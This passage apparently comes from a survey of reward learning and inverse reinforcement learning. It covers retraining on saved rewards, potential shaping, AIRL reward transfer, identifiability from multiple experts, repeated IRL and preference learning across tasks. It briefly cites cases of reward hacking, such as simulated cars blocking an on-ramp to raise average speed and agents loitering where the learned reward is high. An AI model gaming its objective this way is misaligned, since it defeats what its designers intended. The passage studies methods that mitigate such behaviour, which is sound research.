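A new policy trained on a saved reward can also do much better than the policy trained alongside that reward. In *Does Latent Context Help?*, Vaidheeswaran, Jayakody and colleagues (2026) inferred rewards from 3,186 voyages of cargo ships and tankers in the Canadian Arctic. The captains' true reward is unknown, so the researchers measured how often an agent reached its destination. With one of their rewards, the original policy got there in 4.2% of episodes, compared with 8.9% for random movement. A new agent trained from scratch on the same frozen reward got there in 59.2%, so judging the reward by its original policy would have meant discarding a useful reward.

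Other measures were no better at predicting the outcome. When Vaidheeswaran and colleagues computed routes directly from the rewards, a simpler reward, linear in the features of each location, produced the most realistic complete routes. A new agent trained on it reached its destination in 38.5% of episodes at best, and its success rate then fell to 17.5% as it learned to loiter in waters with a high reward. The inferred reward that best predicted the ships' next moves led to an average success rate of 35%, with a standard deviation of 24 percentage points over three runs. To predict a captain's next move, a reward needs to be accurate only along the routes that captains take, but an agent in training also leaves those routes.

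### A repaired reward that mostly held up

The most encouraging retraining result comes from *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025), which describes a method that learns a correction to a flawed, hand-written reward. In a traffic simulator, for example, the original reward is the average speed of all vehicles, and self-driving cars maximise it by blocking the on-ramp so that no other vehicles can join the motorway. The method compares the behaviour of a policy trained on the current reward with that of a reference policy. It then adjusts the reward, with a penalty for changing it where it already agrees with the results of these comparisons.

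Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues trained new policies on the repaired rewards with different random seeds to test for the fragility McKinney and colleagues had described. In traffic control, insulin dosing and pandemic lockdown planning, the new policies came close to the best achievable return, averaged over three seeds. They then kept training well past the number of steps used during the repair. Performance improved in the pandemic task and stayed high in the traffic task, but eventually deteriorated in the insulin task.

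They advise training a new policy for about as many steps as the policies used during the repair. This is practical because it needs no access to the true reward, but it limits how the saved reward can be used. Retraining with a more powerful algorithm would optimise the reward harder than before, and the insulin result gives a reason to worry about that.

These rewards may have worked for retraining because every comparison included a different kind of behaviour, from the reference policy. In a separate experiment, the researchers replaced half of the comparisons with pairs from the current policy alone. Learning became less efficient and less stable, although this version eventually did better in the pandemic task. Using a randomly initialised reference policy made little difference, and the researchers conclude that the range of states and actions the reference policy covers matters, not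 how well it performs. But both experiments evaluated the policies used in the repair rather than new ones, so they don't show how coverage affects retraining.

Another possible reason is that the handwritten reward gives sensible values in many places where there are no comparisons, which a network starting from scratch cannot do. When Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues started from a random reward in a gridworld, the repair did not reach near-optimal performance.

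### Questions close to the current policy

When a learner can ask only a few questions, it has good reason to ask about its current policy's behaviour. Hu and colleagues did this to address query-policy misalignment, and it made their agents learn faster. But each question about current behaviour leaves one fewer for the states an untrained policy passes through, or for states that the reward overrates and the current policy happens to avoid. The relearning results therefore suggest that focusing questions on the current policy could improve that policy but produce a reward that is worse for training the next one.

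*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) illustrates part of this trade-off with a toy experiment. The agent chooses a point on a square, and a network with only four hidden units estimates the reward there. At first the estimate is accurate near the initial policy's choices. As the policy moves, the estimate becomes less accurate, and the true reward rises and then falls. Refitting the network with more weight on data near the current policy makes it accurate there again, and after three rounds of policy training the policy is close to optimal. Such a small network probably cannot fit the whole square at once, so refitting it near the current policy may make it less accurate near the starting point. The experiment does not test this by training a new policy from the start on the final reward.

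The other relearning experiments don't settle the matter either. McKinney and colleagues drew their pairs at random from the sampler's segments and varied how long the sampler trained, not how they chose the questions, so it is an inference that the choice of questions would have a similar effect. Hu and colleagues did vary the choice by mixing in clips from the agent's whole history, but they evaluated the agent that was learning at the time. None of these studies compares questions near the current policy with more widely spread ones and then scores both the original policy and a new one. Hu and colleagues' setup would allow this comparison if the rewards were then frozen and a new policy trained from scratch.

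The corridor experiments with IDRL come closest to testing a new policy on a saved reward, because Lindner and colleagues compared several query rules and trained a policy after the last query. But IDRL's queries followed its candidate policies along the corridor, so they also covered the parts that a new policy has to cross. A rule that selects queries only from the latest behaviour doesn't guarantee that coverage.

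Reserving some comparisons for early, clumsy behaviour may not be a sufficient precaution. In their gridworld experiments, McKinney and colleagues took a tenth of the comparisons from random movement at the start, but single reward networks still failed in the two-room world. This may be because an agent moving at random seldom gets through a gap two cells wide.

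## Moving a reward to changed dynamics: adversarial inverse reinforcement learning

In the relearning experiments, the dynamics were the same for the new policy as for the old one. If the dynamics change too, the identifiability problem starts to matter, because rewards that produce the same behaviour in the source environment can produce different behaviour when the same actions have different effects.

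### Potential shaping

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) described the most important family of such rewards in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*. Give every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and add

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward for each move from a state s to a next state s′. This is potential shaping. Arriving in a state adds its discounted potential, and leaving it one step later subtracts the same amount, so over a whole trajectory everything cancels except −Φ of the start state. No policy can change where it starts. The returns of all policies therefore shift by the same amount, and the best policy is still the best. Ng and colleagues also proved a converse: apart from shaping and positive linear rescaling, any change to the reward may lead to a worse policy unless one knows more about the environment.

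Designers can use shaping to speed up learning, as Sapora and colleagues did. For anyone who infers rewards from behaviour it is a nuisance, because behaviour in a single environment never reveals Φ. An expert who sometimes errs doesn't solve the problem. Suppose the expert picks action a in state s with probability π(a|s) = exp(Q(s, a) − V(s)). Here Q(s, a) is the value of taking a and then carrying on optimally, V(s) is the value of being in s, and both include a bonus for varied choices. Since Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γE[V(s′)], taking logarithms gives

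r(s, a) = log π(a|s) + V(s) − γE[V(s′)].

Unlimited demonstrations determine π but not V, and every choice of V gives a reward that explains the expert's behaviour perfectly. With ten states and five actions, there are 50 unknown rewards. The policy provides only 40 independent numbers, because the probabilities in each state add up to 1, so the ten values of V remain undetermined. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) fully characterises the rewards that lead to a given policy of this kind.

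### Swapping two destinations

A small example without discounting shows the damage. From the start, an agent can go left to room A or right to room B, and the episode ends when it leaves either room. The true reward is 1 for going right and 0 for every other action. If we give A a potential of 5 and add the shaping to the state-action reward, going left earns 5, leaving A earns −5, going right still earns 1, and leaving B still earns 0. Then somebody swaps the rooms, so that left leads to B and right leads to A.

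| Choice at the start | True return, either layout | Learned return, original layout | Learned return, swapped layout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 0 | 5 − 5 = 0 | 5 + 0 = 5 |
| Right | 1 | 1 + 0 = 1 | 1 − 5 = −4 |

In the original layout, the learned reward gives exactly the right returns. In the swapped layout, it gives a return of 5 for going left and −4 for the alternative, and the agent has a regret of 1.

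The bonus of 5 was for arriving in A, but the learned reward attaches it to the action "left". If the learner had kept the potentials separately and recomputed the shaping from the actual next state, going left would earn 0 in the new layout. Going right would earn 1 + 5, then −5 on leaving A, for a total of 1, so right would still be the better action. Shaping leaves the optimal policy unchanged under any dynamics, as long as it is computed from the agent's actual transitions.

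### Separating the reward from the shaping

Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, built a method on this distinction. Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL) trains a policy together with a discriminator, a classifier that estimates whether a step came from the expert or from the policy. For a step from s to s′ by action a, the discriminator's estimate that the expert took it is

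D = exp(f) / (exp(f) + π(a|s)), with f = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s),

where π(a|s) is the probability that the current policy gives to the action, and g and h are learned functions. The method repeats these steps:

- run the policy in the source environment and collect its trajectories;
- train g and h so that D separates the expert's steps from the policy's;
- improve the policy with log D − log(1 − D) as its reward, which works out as f − log π(a|s).

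At the optimum, the policy matches the expert and the discriminator's best output is D = ½ everywhere. This requires exp(f) to equal the expert's action probabilities, so f = log π(a|s), where π is the expert's policy. This is the expert's *advantage*, the value of an action minus the value of the state where the expert takes it.

On its own, f would transfer badly. It scores an action by how likely the expert is to take it in the source environment, so a new policy trained on f tends to copy the expert even where copying no longer works. Fu and colleagues call such a reward entangled with the dynamics. They therefore let g depend only on the current state. Because g can't favor one action over another in the same state, differences between actions have to go into h. After training, the researchers discard h and keep g. If the dynamics are deterministic and the true reward also depends only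 on the state, then at the optimum g is the true reward plus a constant, and h is the value of each state plus a constant.

Fu and colleagues first checked this in small random environments with 16 states and four actions, where only one state had a reward. When the learned reward could depend only on the state, AIRL recovered the true reward up to a constant. When it could also depend on the action, AIRL learned a shaped reward.

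### A moved wall and two disabled legs

Fu and colleagues' main tests used two simulated control tasks in which the dynamics changed after the reward was final. In the first, a point had to reach a goal in a small maze. The expert went left around a wall, but in the target environment the agent had to go right. In the second, the expert was a four-legged ant that ran forwards, and they then shrank and disabled its two front legs. The experts were policies trained on the true reward, which the learner never saw.

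Two other methods served as baselines. Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL) learns only a policy, so the researchers moved that policy to the target environment unchanged. GAN-GCL also learns a reward against a discriminator, but its discriminator judges whole trajectories instead of single steps. The scores are average true returns over five runs:

| Method | Learned reward depends on | Maze | Ant |
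|---|---|---|---|
| AIRL | State only | −8.82 | 130.3 |
| AIRL | State and action | −31.2 | −41.4 |
| GAN-GCL | State only | −41.8 | −43.4 |
| GAN-GCL | State and action | −40.2 | −44.8 |
| GAIL, policy transferred | No reward learned | −29.9 | −58.8 |
| New policy trained on the true reward | No reward learned | −8.45 | 315.5 |

In the maze, the restriction made AIRL's learned reward almost as good as the true one. Without it, the learned reward led the agent to follow the expert's old path into the wall, and the agent did about as badly as it did with GAIL's transferred policy. The restriction did not help GAN-GCL, which Fu and colleagues found to perform poorly even in the source environment.

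The result for the ant is more mixed. It learned to turn and crawl forwards on its hind legs when trained with the state-only reward, while the other transfer methods didn't get it moving forwards. But its score of 130.3 is only 41% of what the same training algorithm achieved with the true reward. One possible reason is that the disabled ant passes through postures that were probably rare in the demonstrations. The expert ant ran sideways, whereas the disabled ant has to face forwards before it crawls.

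Restricting the reward to states can also lower performance when the dynamics stay the same. In HalfCheetah, AIRL scored 1,839.8 with a reward that depended on states and actions, but only 891.9 with a state-only reward. A function of the state cannot directly represent HalfCheetah's penalty for large actions, which may explain part of the gap. In Swimmer and Pendulum, the two versions scored almost the same.

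### What the guarantee assumes

Fu and colleagues prove that, under two conditions, a state-only reward that explains the expert in the source environment gives the right optimal policy under all dynamics. One condition is that the true reward depends only on the state. The other concerns the source dynamics, and the proof shows why it matters. If two state-only rewards r and r′ lead to the same policy, their difference must be a shaping term:

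r′(s) − r(s) = γφ(s′) − φ(s)

for some potential φ. The left side doesn't depend on the action, so every state that the agent can reach from s in one step must have the same φ. Call two states linked if there is some state from which a single step can lead to either of them, and let links form chains. If the chains connect all states, φ is constant, and r′ differs from r only by a constant. An environment meets this condition if, for instance, the agent can get from any state to any other and can also stay where it is.

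This argument works when each action has only one possible outcome. With random outcomes, the two rewards only have to agree on the *average* φ after each action. If every action takes the agent to a completely random state, all states are linked, but the expert's choice of action makes no difference to where it goes. Its behaviour therefore fits every state-only reward, including those that would fail badly under other dynamics. Cao and colleagues replace the linking condition with necessary and sufficient conditions for identifying rewards that don't depend on the action.

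The example with two rooms fails the linking condition, even though its outcomes are certain, because no state leads in one step both to room B and to the end of the episode. A state-only learner can infer that B is better than A, but not whether visiting B is better than skipping both rooms. This would matter if a new layout offered a shortcut to the end.

The condition on the true reward is harder to check because it is an assumption about what the person wants. In the two-room example, the person values going right. A state-only learner would fit the same demonstrations by making B worth 1 more than A. After the swap, it would go left to reach B, and its regret would be 1, as with the badly shaped reward. The restriction helps only if the preference is about places, or if the state includes whatever else the person cares about. For example, a preference for gentle braking fits a state-only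 reward if the state includes the car's deceleration.

A different assumption that fits the demonstrations equally well can lead to the opposite choice. *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* selects one reward by fixing, for each state, the average reward over the actions of a chosen "anchor" policy. If the anchor policy picks every available action equally often and the average must be 0, then leaving A and leaving B both get a reward of 0, because they are the only actions in their rooms. The difference of 1 must then lie in the first move, with −0.5 for left and 0.5 for right. In the swapped layout, this reward sends the agent right, which is correct here but would be wrong for a person who wanted to be in B.

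*Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) analyses AIRL's condition on the dynamics algebraically and studies whether the learned rewards are compatible with other ways of training the policy. *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses random matrix theory to study reward transfer. *oIRL* (2020) extends AIRL to agents that choose among longer pieces of behaviour, called options, and reports rewards and policies that generalise in complex transfer tasks.

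### Demonstrations from a second environment

Instead of assuming what kind of preference the person has, the learner can watch an expert with the same reward under different dynamics. In the example with two rooms, suppose the expert errs in the way described earlier, so that the odds of its choices reveal differences in return. Write L and R for the rewards of going left and right, and a and b for the rewards of leaving A and B. In the original layout the expert goes right 73% of the time, which corresponds to a difference of 1:

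R + b − L − a = 1.

If the expert also goes right 73% of the time after the swap, then

R + a − L − b = 1.

Adding the equations gives R − L = 1, and subtracting them gives a = b. The person prefers going right and has no preference between the rooms. The reward with the false bonus predicted a strong preference for left in the second layout, so the new demonstrations rule it out. The demonstrations still don't show how the reward for leaving a room compares with the reward for the first move, which would matter if a third layout let the agent skip a room.

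Cao and colleagues prove that, for experts of this kind, two sufficiently different environments or two different discount factors can be enough to determine the reward up to a constant. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains what "sufficiently different" has to exclude. Suppose that some potential Φ in the first environment and some potential Ψ in the second turn the true reward into the same wrong reward. Then that wrong reward explains both experts, and neither set of demonstrations can expose it. With E₁ and E₂ for averages under the two dynamics, this happens when

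γ₁E₁[Φ(s′)] − Φ(s) = γ₂E₂[Ψ(s′)] − Ψ(s)

for every state s and every action. Constant potentials can always satisfy these equations, and they only add a constant to the reward. The reward is identifiable up to a constant exactly when there are no other solutions.

For ten states and five actions, this is a system of 50 linear equations with 20 unknown potentials. Constant potentials account for one dimension of solutions, so the test is whether the matrix has rank 19, or in general one less than twice the number of states. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* develops a rank test of this sort for two experts. Anyone who knows both sets of dynamics can run it before collecting demonstrations.

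A rank test gives only a yes or no answer, which is too coarse when the learner has a finite number of demonstrations. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour made this point in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024). They measure how different two environments are by the *principal angles* between the sets of reward changes that demonstrations from each environment cannot rule out. As a simplified example, suppose the unknown reward is a point on a sheet of paper. Demonstrations from each environment confine the point to a strip that runs in the direction of the changes they cannot rule out. The strip's half-width e shrinks as demonstrations accumulate. If the two strips cross at a right angle, an estimate at the centre of their overlap is off by at most about 1.4e. If they cross at ten degrees, the error can reach 11.5e, and at one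 degree about 115e. All three cases pass the rank test, but the last requires far more demonstrations to reach the same accuracy.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour therefore guarantee approximate transfer, meaning that the new policy is within some tolerance of the best one. With two experts, the guarantee covers any new dynamics if the angle between the experts' environments is wide enough. A particular transfer may not require full identification of the reward. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) summarise the earlier result as showing that a reward from one environment transfers to dynamics that depend on sufficiently similar parts of the reward. They then let the learner choose the dynamics in which the expert demonstrates.

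These results require the experts to share one reward and the learner to model their mistakes correctly. Villin and colleagues assume that the learner knows how erratic the expert is, and show that a wrong belief about this adds an error proportional to the expert's actual distance from optimal.

### Choosing among the rewards that remain

Sometimes the learner has no second environment and no good reason to assume a state-only reward, but must still act in the target environment. Most methods then pick one reward that fits the data and optimise it. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, object that such methods give no estimate of how bad the result could be. They propose choosing the policy whose largest regret, over all the rewards that fit the data, is as small as possible. They call this smallest worst-case regret the *uninformativeness*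 of the data for the task.

Suppose the only explanations left in the two-room example are that the person values going right or that the person values being in B. After the swap, going right has a regret of 0 under the first explanation and 1 under the second, and going left has the reverse. Either choice could therefore have a regret of 1, whereas tossing a coin has an expected regret of 0.5 under both explanations. No policy has a lower worst-case expected regret, so the uninformativeness of the demonstrations is 0.5. In the original layout it would be 0, because going right is optimal under both explanations.

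Lazzati and Metelli demonstrate the idea on a simpler task than planning. A simulated person, Alice, assigns values of 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2 to three kinds of object on a three-lane road. The learner must estimate how much more she likes a policy that always steers right than one that always steers left. The true difference is 0.39. After one demonstration, two comparisons of policies and three comparisons of trajectories, any difference between −0.62 and 1.02 is still possible. The robust estimate is the midpoint, 0.2, which can be wrong by at most 0.82, whereas an arbitrary reward from the set could give an error of up to 1.64. Because the range includes zero, the learner can't tell which policy Alice prefers. If it had to choose, steering right could lose up to 0.62 and steering left up to 1.02.

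Using the worst case to plan under new dynamics has two difficulties. First, the worst case is unbounded unless the size of the reward is limited. In the two-room example, going right after the swap would have a regret of 9 if the true reward had a potential of 5 on A, and 999 if the potential were 500. Somebody has to choose the limit, and that choice affects which policy looks safest. Second, the worst case is hard to compute in general. Lazzati and Metelli's algorithm compares two given policies but does not search for the best policy in a new environment.

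Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, instead look for the policy with the lowest regret averaged over the rewards that fit. Minimising this average regret is the same as finding the best policy for the average reward, which is an ordinary planning problem. The two are equivalent because the best possible return under a reward r doesn't depend on the chosen policy, and that policy's own return is linear in r.

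An average over rewards needs weights, and giving equal weight to all rewards between −1 and 1 favours some policies over others. Suppose an agent can go left and finish, or go right and then choose between two further actions. If all four rewards are independent and uniform between −1 and 1, going right is best about 64% of the time, because the second choice gives the agent a better chance of a high reward. Equal weights are therefore a prior belief that favours going right. Lazzati and Metelli prove that such biases exist, and remove them by limiting the values and advantages that a reward produces instead of the reward itself. Every deterministic policy in the source environment then gets the same total weight, although this may not hold in the target environment.

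With these weights, if the expert always acts optimally, the average reward in every state the expert visits is 1 for the expert's action and 0 for all others, after rescaling. The learner can find this reward from demonstrations alone. By Lazzati and Metelli's bound, about 60 trajectories are enough to recover it exactly with 95% confidence when the expert visits 20 states and the rarest appears in a tenth of all trajectories.

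Even an exact estimate of the average reward does not estimate the true reward. Optimising the average reward means repeating the expert's actions wherever possible. In simulations on a ten-by-ten grid, the expert moved right for a few steps and stopped. The target environment reversed the effect of all four arrows, so when the resulting policy tried to press the same arrows as the expert, the agent moved the other way. If the expert was trying to reach the cell where it stopped, repeating its actions is a mistake. The simulations started from an expert's policy rather than a true reward, so they illustrate what the method does but do not measure its regret.

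For an expert who errs in the way AIRL assumes, the average reward is log π(a|s). This is the same advantage function that AIRL's f recovers, and Fu and colleagues rejected it because it encourages mimicry. Their conclusion differs from Lazzati and Metelli's because they assume more about the expert's preference. In the maze and ant tests, the learner could rely on the preference being about states, and that assumption accounts for most of the improvement. Lazzati and Metelli assume no such knowledge, so repeating the expert's actions is a defensible compromise among explanations that the data cannot separate. When the person is known to care about destinations, it is better to use that knowledge than to average over all the explanations.

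If the worst-case regret is too high, Lazzati and Metelli advise collecting more feedback where possible. As with the locked nursery, the learner can ask the person directly. Before the rooms change places, it can ask whether going right into A is better than going left into B, although the current layout allows neither. The answer distinguishes between the two explanations and reduces the worst-case regret after the swap from 0.5 to 0.

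## One hidden reward across a series of tasks: repeated inverse reinforcement learning

A change of task usually replaces only part of the reward. When a self-driving car leaves the motorway and has to park, its goal changes, but its passenger still wants it to be considerate to other drivers. Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017), in *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, therefore write the reward in each task as θ* + R. The task reward R is known, and might be given for parking successfully. A car that optimised R alone might park well but block in other cars. The lasting reward θ*, which here includes consideration for other drivers, is the same in every task, and the learner has to infer it from the person's behaviour.

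The start states, the dynamics and R can change from task to task, and the learner knows them each time. Amin and colleagues assume that θ* assigns each state a number between −1 and 1, and that the person's demonstrations are optimal for θ* + R.

### A good result on one task and a surprise on the next

Suppose a garden robot spends each task in one of three places: the path, the lawn or the flower bed. The lasting reward is 0 for the path, −0.2 for the lawn and −0.8 for the bed, and the robot's first estimate is 0 for all three. Returns are averages per step because Amin and colleagues rescale visitation frequencies to add up to 1.

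| Task | Task reward (lawn, bed) | Robot's estimate of θ* (lawn, bed) | Robot's choice | Person's choice | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mowing | 0.6, 0 | 0, 0 | Lawn | Lawn | 0 |
| Raking leaves | 0.5, 0.6 | 0, 0 | Bed | Lawn | 0.5 |
| Waiting | 0, 0 | 0.33, −0.33 | Lawn | Path | 0.2 |

The robot mows correctly even though its estimate is wrong. The task reward for mowing is so high that the person would make the same choice under about two thirds of all possible lasting rewards, so the success is weak evidence about θ*. The task reward for raking is almost the same on the lawn as in the bed, so the better choice depends on the lasting reward, and the robot's wrong estimate leads it to trample the flowers.

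### What a mistake rules out

In each task the robot proposes a policy. If its regret is at most some tolerance ε, the person accepts it and the robot learns nothing. Otherwise the person demonstrates the right policy. Let x be the visitation frequencies of the robot's policy, x* those of the person's, and c the robot's current estimate of θ*. Two inequalities hold after a mistake:

- (θ* + R) · (x* − x) > ε, because the person objected;
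- (c + R) · (x* − x) ≤ 0, because the robot's policy was the best one under its estimate.

Subtracting the second from the first removes the task reward:

(θ* − c) · (x* − x) > ε.

The learner can therefore discard every candidate θ for which (θ − c) · (x* − x) is negative. With two unknown rewards, these candidates lie on one side of a straight line through the current estimate.

The algorithm encloses the remaining candidate rewards in an ellipse and uses its centre as the next estimate. In the garden, the first ellipse is a circle of radius √2 around (0, 0), which just contains the square of possible rewards. After the raking mistake, x* − x is (1, 0) − (0, 1) = (1, −1), so the robot discards every candidate in which the bed is worth more than the lawn. The smallest ellipse around the remaining half-circle is centred at (0.33, −0.33) and has 77% of the circle's area.

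The robot now avoids the bed, but it wrongly estimates that the person likes it to be on the lawn, so it waits there. The person demonstrates waiting on the path instead. This time x* − x is (−1, 0), and the robot discards every candidate whose value for the lawn is above 0.33. The new centre is (−0.11, −0.56), and with this estimate the robot would choose correctly in all three tasks.

With d unknown rewards, each mistake shrinks the volume of the ellipse (or its higher-dimensional equivalent) at least by a factor of e^(−1/(2(d + 1))). But the volume cannot shrink forever, because the algorithm never discards a candidate that is within ε/2 of θ* in every entry. Amin and colleagues conclude that

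number of mistakes ≤ 2d(d + 1) ln(4√d/ε).

This bound holds for any number of tasks, even if an adversary picks each one after seeing how the learner behaves. For the garden, with d = 2 and ε = 0.1, the bound is 48 mistakes. With ten states, d is 9 because one state serves as the zero point, and the bound is 861. If the reward is a weighted sum of features, d is the number of features and the number of states doesn't matter.

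The worst-case number of mistakes must grow with d. Amin and colleagues describe an adversary that tests one entry of θ* at a time and sets the task reward so that any learner has about an even chance of being wrong. This forces the learner to make at least on the order of d log(1/ε) mistakes.

### When the learner chooses the tasks

A learner that can choose its own tasks can determine θ* itself, up to a constant. Adding a constant doesn't change which policies are optimal, but any other difference between two candidates does in some task. If R is the negative of one candidate, all policies are equally good under that candidate. Under the other, some states are still better than others, and there are dynamics in which the agent has to choose between them. Tasks that vary enough can therefore distinguish even rewards that differ only by potential shaping.

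Amin and colleagues' procedure uses an artificial environment. In every state except a reference state worth 0, one action keeps the person in place and the other moves them permanently to the reference state. The person stays in state s only if θ*(s) + R(s) is at least 0, so the demonstration shows whether θ*(s) is above or below −R(s). The learner then sets the next task reward to halve the remaining interval for each state. After k demonstrations, the midpoint of each interval is within 2^(−k) of the truth, so seven demonstrations are enough for an accuracy of 0.01.

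This number does not depend on the number of states, but only because each demonstration covers all of them. With 1,000 states, one demonstration contains about as many answers as 1,000 of Regan and Boutilier's yes-or-no questions. Each demonstration also requires a person to act sensibly in a world built for the purpose.

Amin and colleagues prove that a learner that can choose only the task rewards, in a fixed environment, can still identify θ* using on the order of d² log(d/ε) tasks. The accuracy depends on how much visitation frequencies differ between policies. No choice of task reward can reveal the hidden reward for the locked nursery, because no policy visits it.

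### Doing well without knowing the reward

The mistake bound for adversarial tasks does not guarantee that the learner finds θ*. If the same task comes up every day, the robot can copy the first demonstration forever, make no more mistakes and learn nothing else. After its two mistakes, the garden robot still values the bed at −0.56 instead of −0.8. That error would cause another mistake if, for instance, a task gave a reward between 0.56 and 0.7 for entering the bed and nothing for the lawn. Until such a task arrives, a more accurate estimate would not improve any decision by more than the tolerance. This supports asking again later, and the bound also limits how many corrections the person must ever give.

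*Optimal and Efficient Online Inverse Optimization* (Gupta, Guruganesh and colleagues, 2026) proves a sharper version for a closely related problem. In each round, the learner recommends one of several options and then sees which one an expert prefers. The expert's weights and the options are vectors of length at most 1. The paper bounds the total regret instead of the number of mistakes, so a large mistake counts for more than a small one. With d weights, the total regret stays below 13√d over any number of rounds, and no learner can improve on the order √d. The only guarantee about the final estimate is that it lies within about 1.46 of the true weights. This doesn't show that the estimate gets any closer to the truth, because the learner starts from an estimate of 0, which is already within 1.

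The drawback is that supervision never ends. Amin and colleagues' bound limits how many mistakes the learner makes but not when it makes them, so the garden robot's last one could come on its ten-thousandth task. The person has to keep checking every proposal, because accepting many in a row does not show that the mistakes are over. Amin and colleagues point out that identifying θ* would relieve the person of this duty, which is a good reason for someone who can't keep checking to put in the effort to learn the reward accurately.

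Each mistake must also do little harm. In the formal model the robot submits a policy, so a person could reject it before the robot acts and lose only the time it takes to give a demonstration. If the person sees the result only after the robot has acted, the same bound allows 48 trampled flower beds or 48 accidents.

The person may not recognise that a policy is suboptimal, and Amin and colleagues argue that such a policy shouldn't count as a mistake. That is reasonable for measuring surprise, but it excludes hidden losses such as the pear that nobody knew the robot could fetch. The person may also demonstrate badly. *Online Inverse Linear Optimization* (Sakaue, Tsuchiya and colleagues, 2025) gives a bound for the problem that Gupta and colleagues study. The bound grows slowly with the number of rounds, and has an extra term that grows with the square root of the expert's total suboptimality.

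Finally, people usually demonstrate single trajectories, not complete policies. Amin and colleagues let the person take over in the state where the robot erred, since someone starting from the beginning might never reach it. Because one trajectory is a noisy sample, their algorithm collects a batch of mistakes before discarding any candidate rewards. The bound on mistakes then grows with 1/ε², up to logarithmic factors, instead of log(1/ε), so making the tolerance ε ten times stricter can mean about a hundred times as many mistakes.

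### Learning from earlier tasks which rewards are likely

Repeated IRL requires someone to write down each task reward. *Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop RL* (Hejna and Sadigh, 2022) removes this requirement. The robot learns the whole reward of a new task from comparisons of short clips, starting from a reward network trained on earlier tasks. For example, data on opening windows and drawers could help it learn what counts as opening a door.

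The pre-training uses MAML, which looks for network weights that are easy to adapt. It takes a trial step of gradient descent on the comparisons from each earlier task, measures the error after that step, and adjusts the starting weights to reduce the total error over all tasks. On a new task, most questions are about pairs of clips on which three reward networks disagree. After each batch of answers, the algorithm resets the networks to their pre-trained weights and adapts them again to all the answers so far. Performance was worse without these resets, though generally still better than PEBBLE's.

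Hejna and Sadigh pre-trained on ten tasks from Meta-World, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm, and tested on six others. They allowed from 200 comparisons (for closing a window or a door) to 2,500 (for sweeping an object into a hole). These budgets were a twentieth of the largest that PEBBLE's developers had used. In every task except pressing a button, the robot eventually did as well as one trained on the true reward, whereas PEBBLE failed to learn a useful policy with so few comparisons.

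The saving doesn't count the comparisons used in pre-training. There were 1.5 million of these (ten earlier tasks, with 25 variations each and 6,000 comparisons per variation), all labelled by a program that knew the true reward. The six test budgets total 4,900 comparisons, about 93,000 fewer than if they were 20 times as large. If people had labelled the pre-training comparisons, it would take roughly 100 new tasks of this kind to save as much labelling as they had done.

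The method needed so few queries that Hejna and Sadigh could also use answers from a person. One experienced user trained policies for four tasks with 36 to 100 queries each, including those the user skipped. With the pre-trained reward, the robot could learn to close a window, which it could not do with PEBBLE. But the pre-trained reward hindered learning to close a door, probably because it encouraged the robot to grasp the handle first when slamming the arm into the door was enough. Hejna and Sadigh expect training from scratch to work better for a task very unlike the earlier ones.

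Amin and colleagues' learner carries over a set of candidates for one fixed reward, and its guarantee holds even for tasks chosen to make it fail. Hejna and Sadigh's robot instead carries over a starting point, which helps only if the new task resembles the old ones. This starting point doesn't separately represent the person's lasting preferences, and no theorem bounds the robot's mistakes.

In *PrefO2O*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) retested Hejna and Sadigh's method with far fewer labels. They used 100 human comparisons from each source task, usually three tasks in all, and 100 more on the new task. The method performed poorly throughout. This shows how much the saving depends on the pre-training labels, and it does not contradict the original result, which relied on 5,000 times as many.

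Wang and colleagues' own method uses the same source labels and collects none for the new task. It trains a network to represent the difference between the two clips in each comparison, in a form meant to be similar across tasks. During training on the new task, it matches unlabelled pairs of clips to labelled pairs from the earlier tasks and copies their labels, giving less weight to doubtful matches. In simulated manipulation and walking tasks, they report that the resulting policies matched or exceeded those trained with labels computed from the true reward. When the source tasks used a different type of robot, performance fell by 5 to 15 percentage points.

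Both sets of experiments mainly score whether the robot completes the task and don't test whether a lasting preference carries over. A robot that knocked over a vase on its way to close the window could still count as successful. The robot that opened the wrong drawer in *CriticHack* is a reason for caution, because its reward model, introduced in *Robometer* (2026), had learned from many tasks and robots and was meant to generalise to new tasks.

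## Choosing the environments in which the expert is asked

Amin and colleagues' learner needed only a handful of demonstrations when it could place the expert in an artificial environment designed to reveal the hidden reward. Few real learners can do this, but many can choose among ordinary variations of an environment. A robotics lab can change an object's weight or friction, and a driving simulator can change road conditions. Villin and colleagues point out that such changes are often easy to make, whereas every demonstration takes a skilled operator's time. It can therefore be worth choosing carefully where the expert demonstrates next.

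### Looking for the environment where the estimate would fail

Kleine Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis (2024), in *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, let the learner pick an environment from a set, watch the expert there, update its reward estimate and pick again. The learner keeps a probability distribution over reward functions. For each environment T, it computes the lowest expected regret that any policy can achieve:

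score(T) = min over π of E[best return in T under R − return of π in T under R],

where the average is over rewards R drawn from the distribution. The policy that achieves the minimum is the optimal policy for the average reward. The learner then picks the environment with the highest score, which is where it expects its current estimate to do worst.

Suppose the household robot's reward model assigns tidying a reward of 1 per step in the kitchen and 0.6 in the study, both with certainty, and gives equal probability to 0 and 0.9 in the nursery. The expected reward in the nursery is 0.45 per step.

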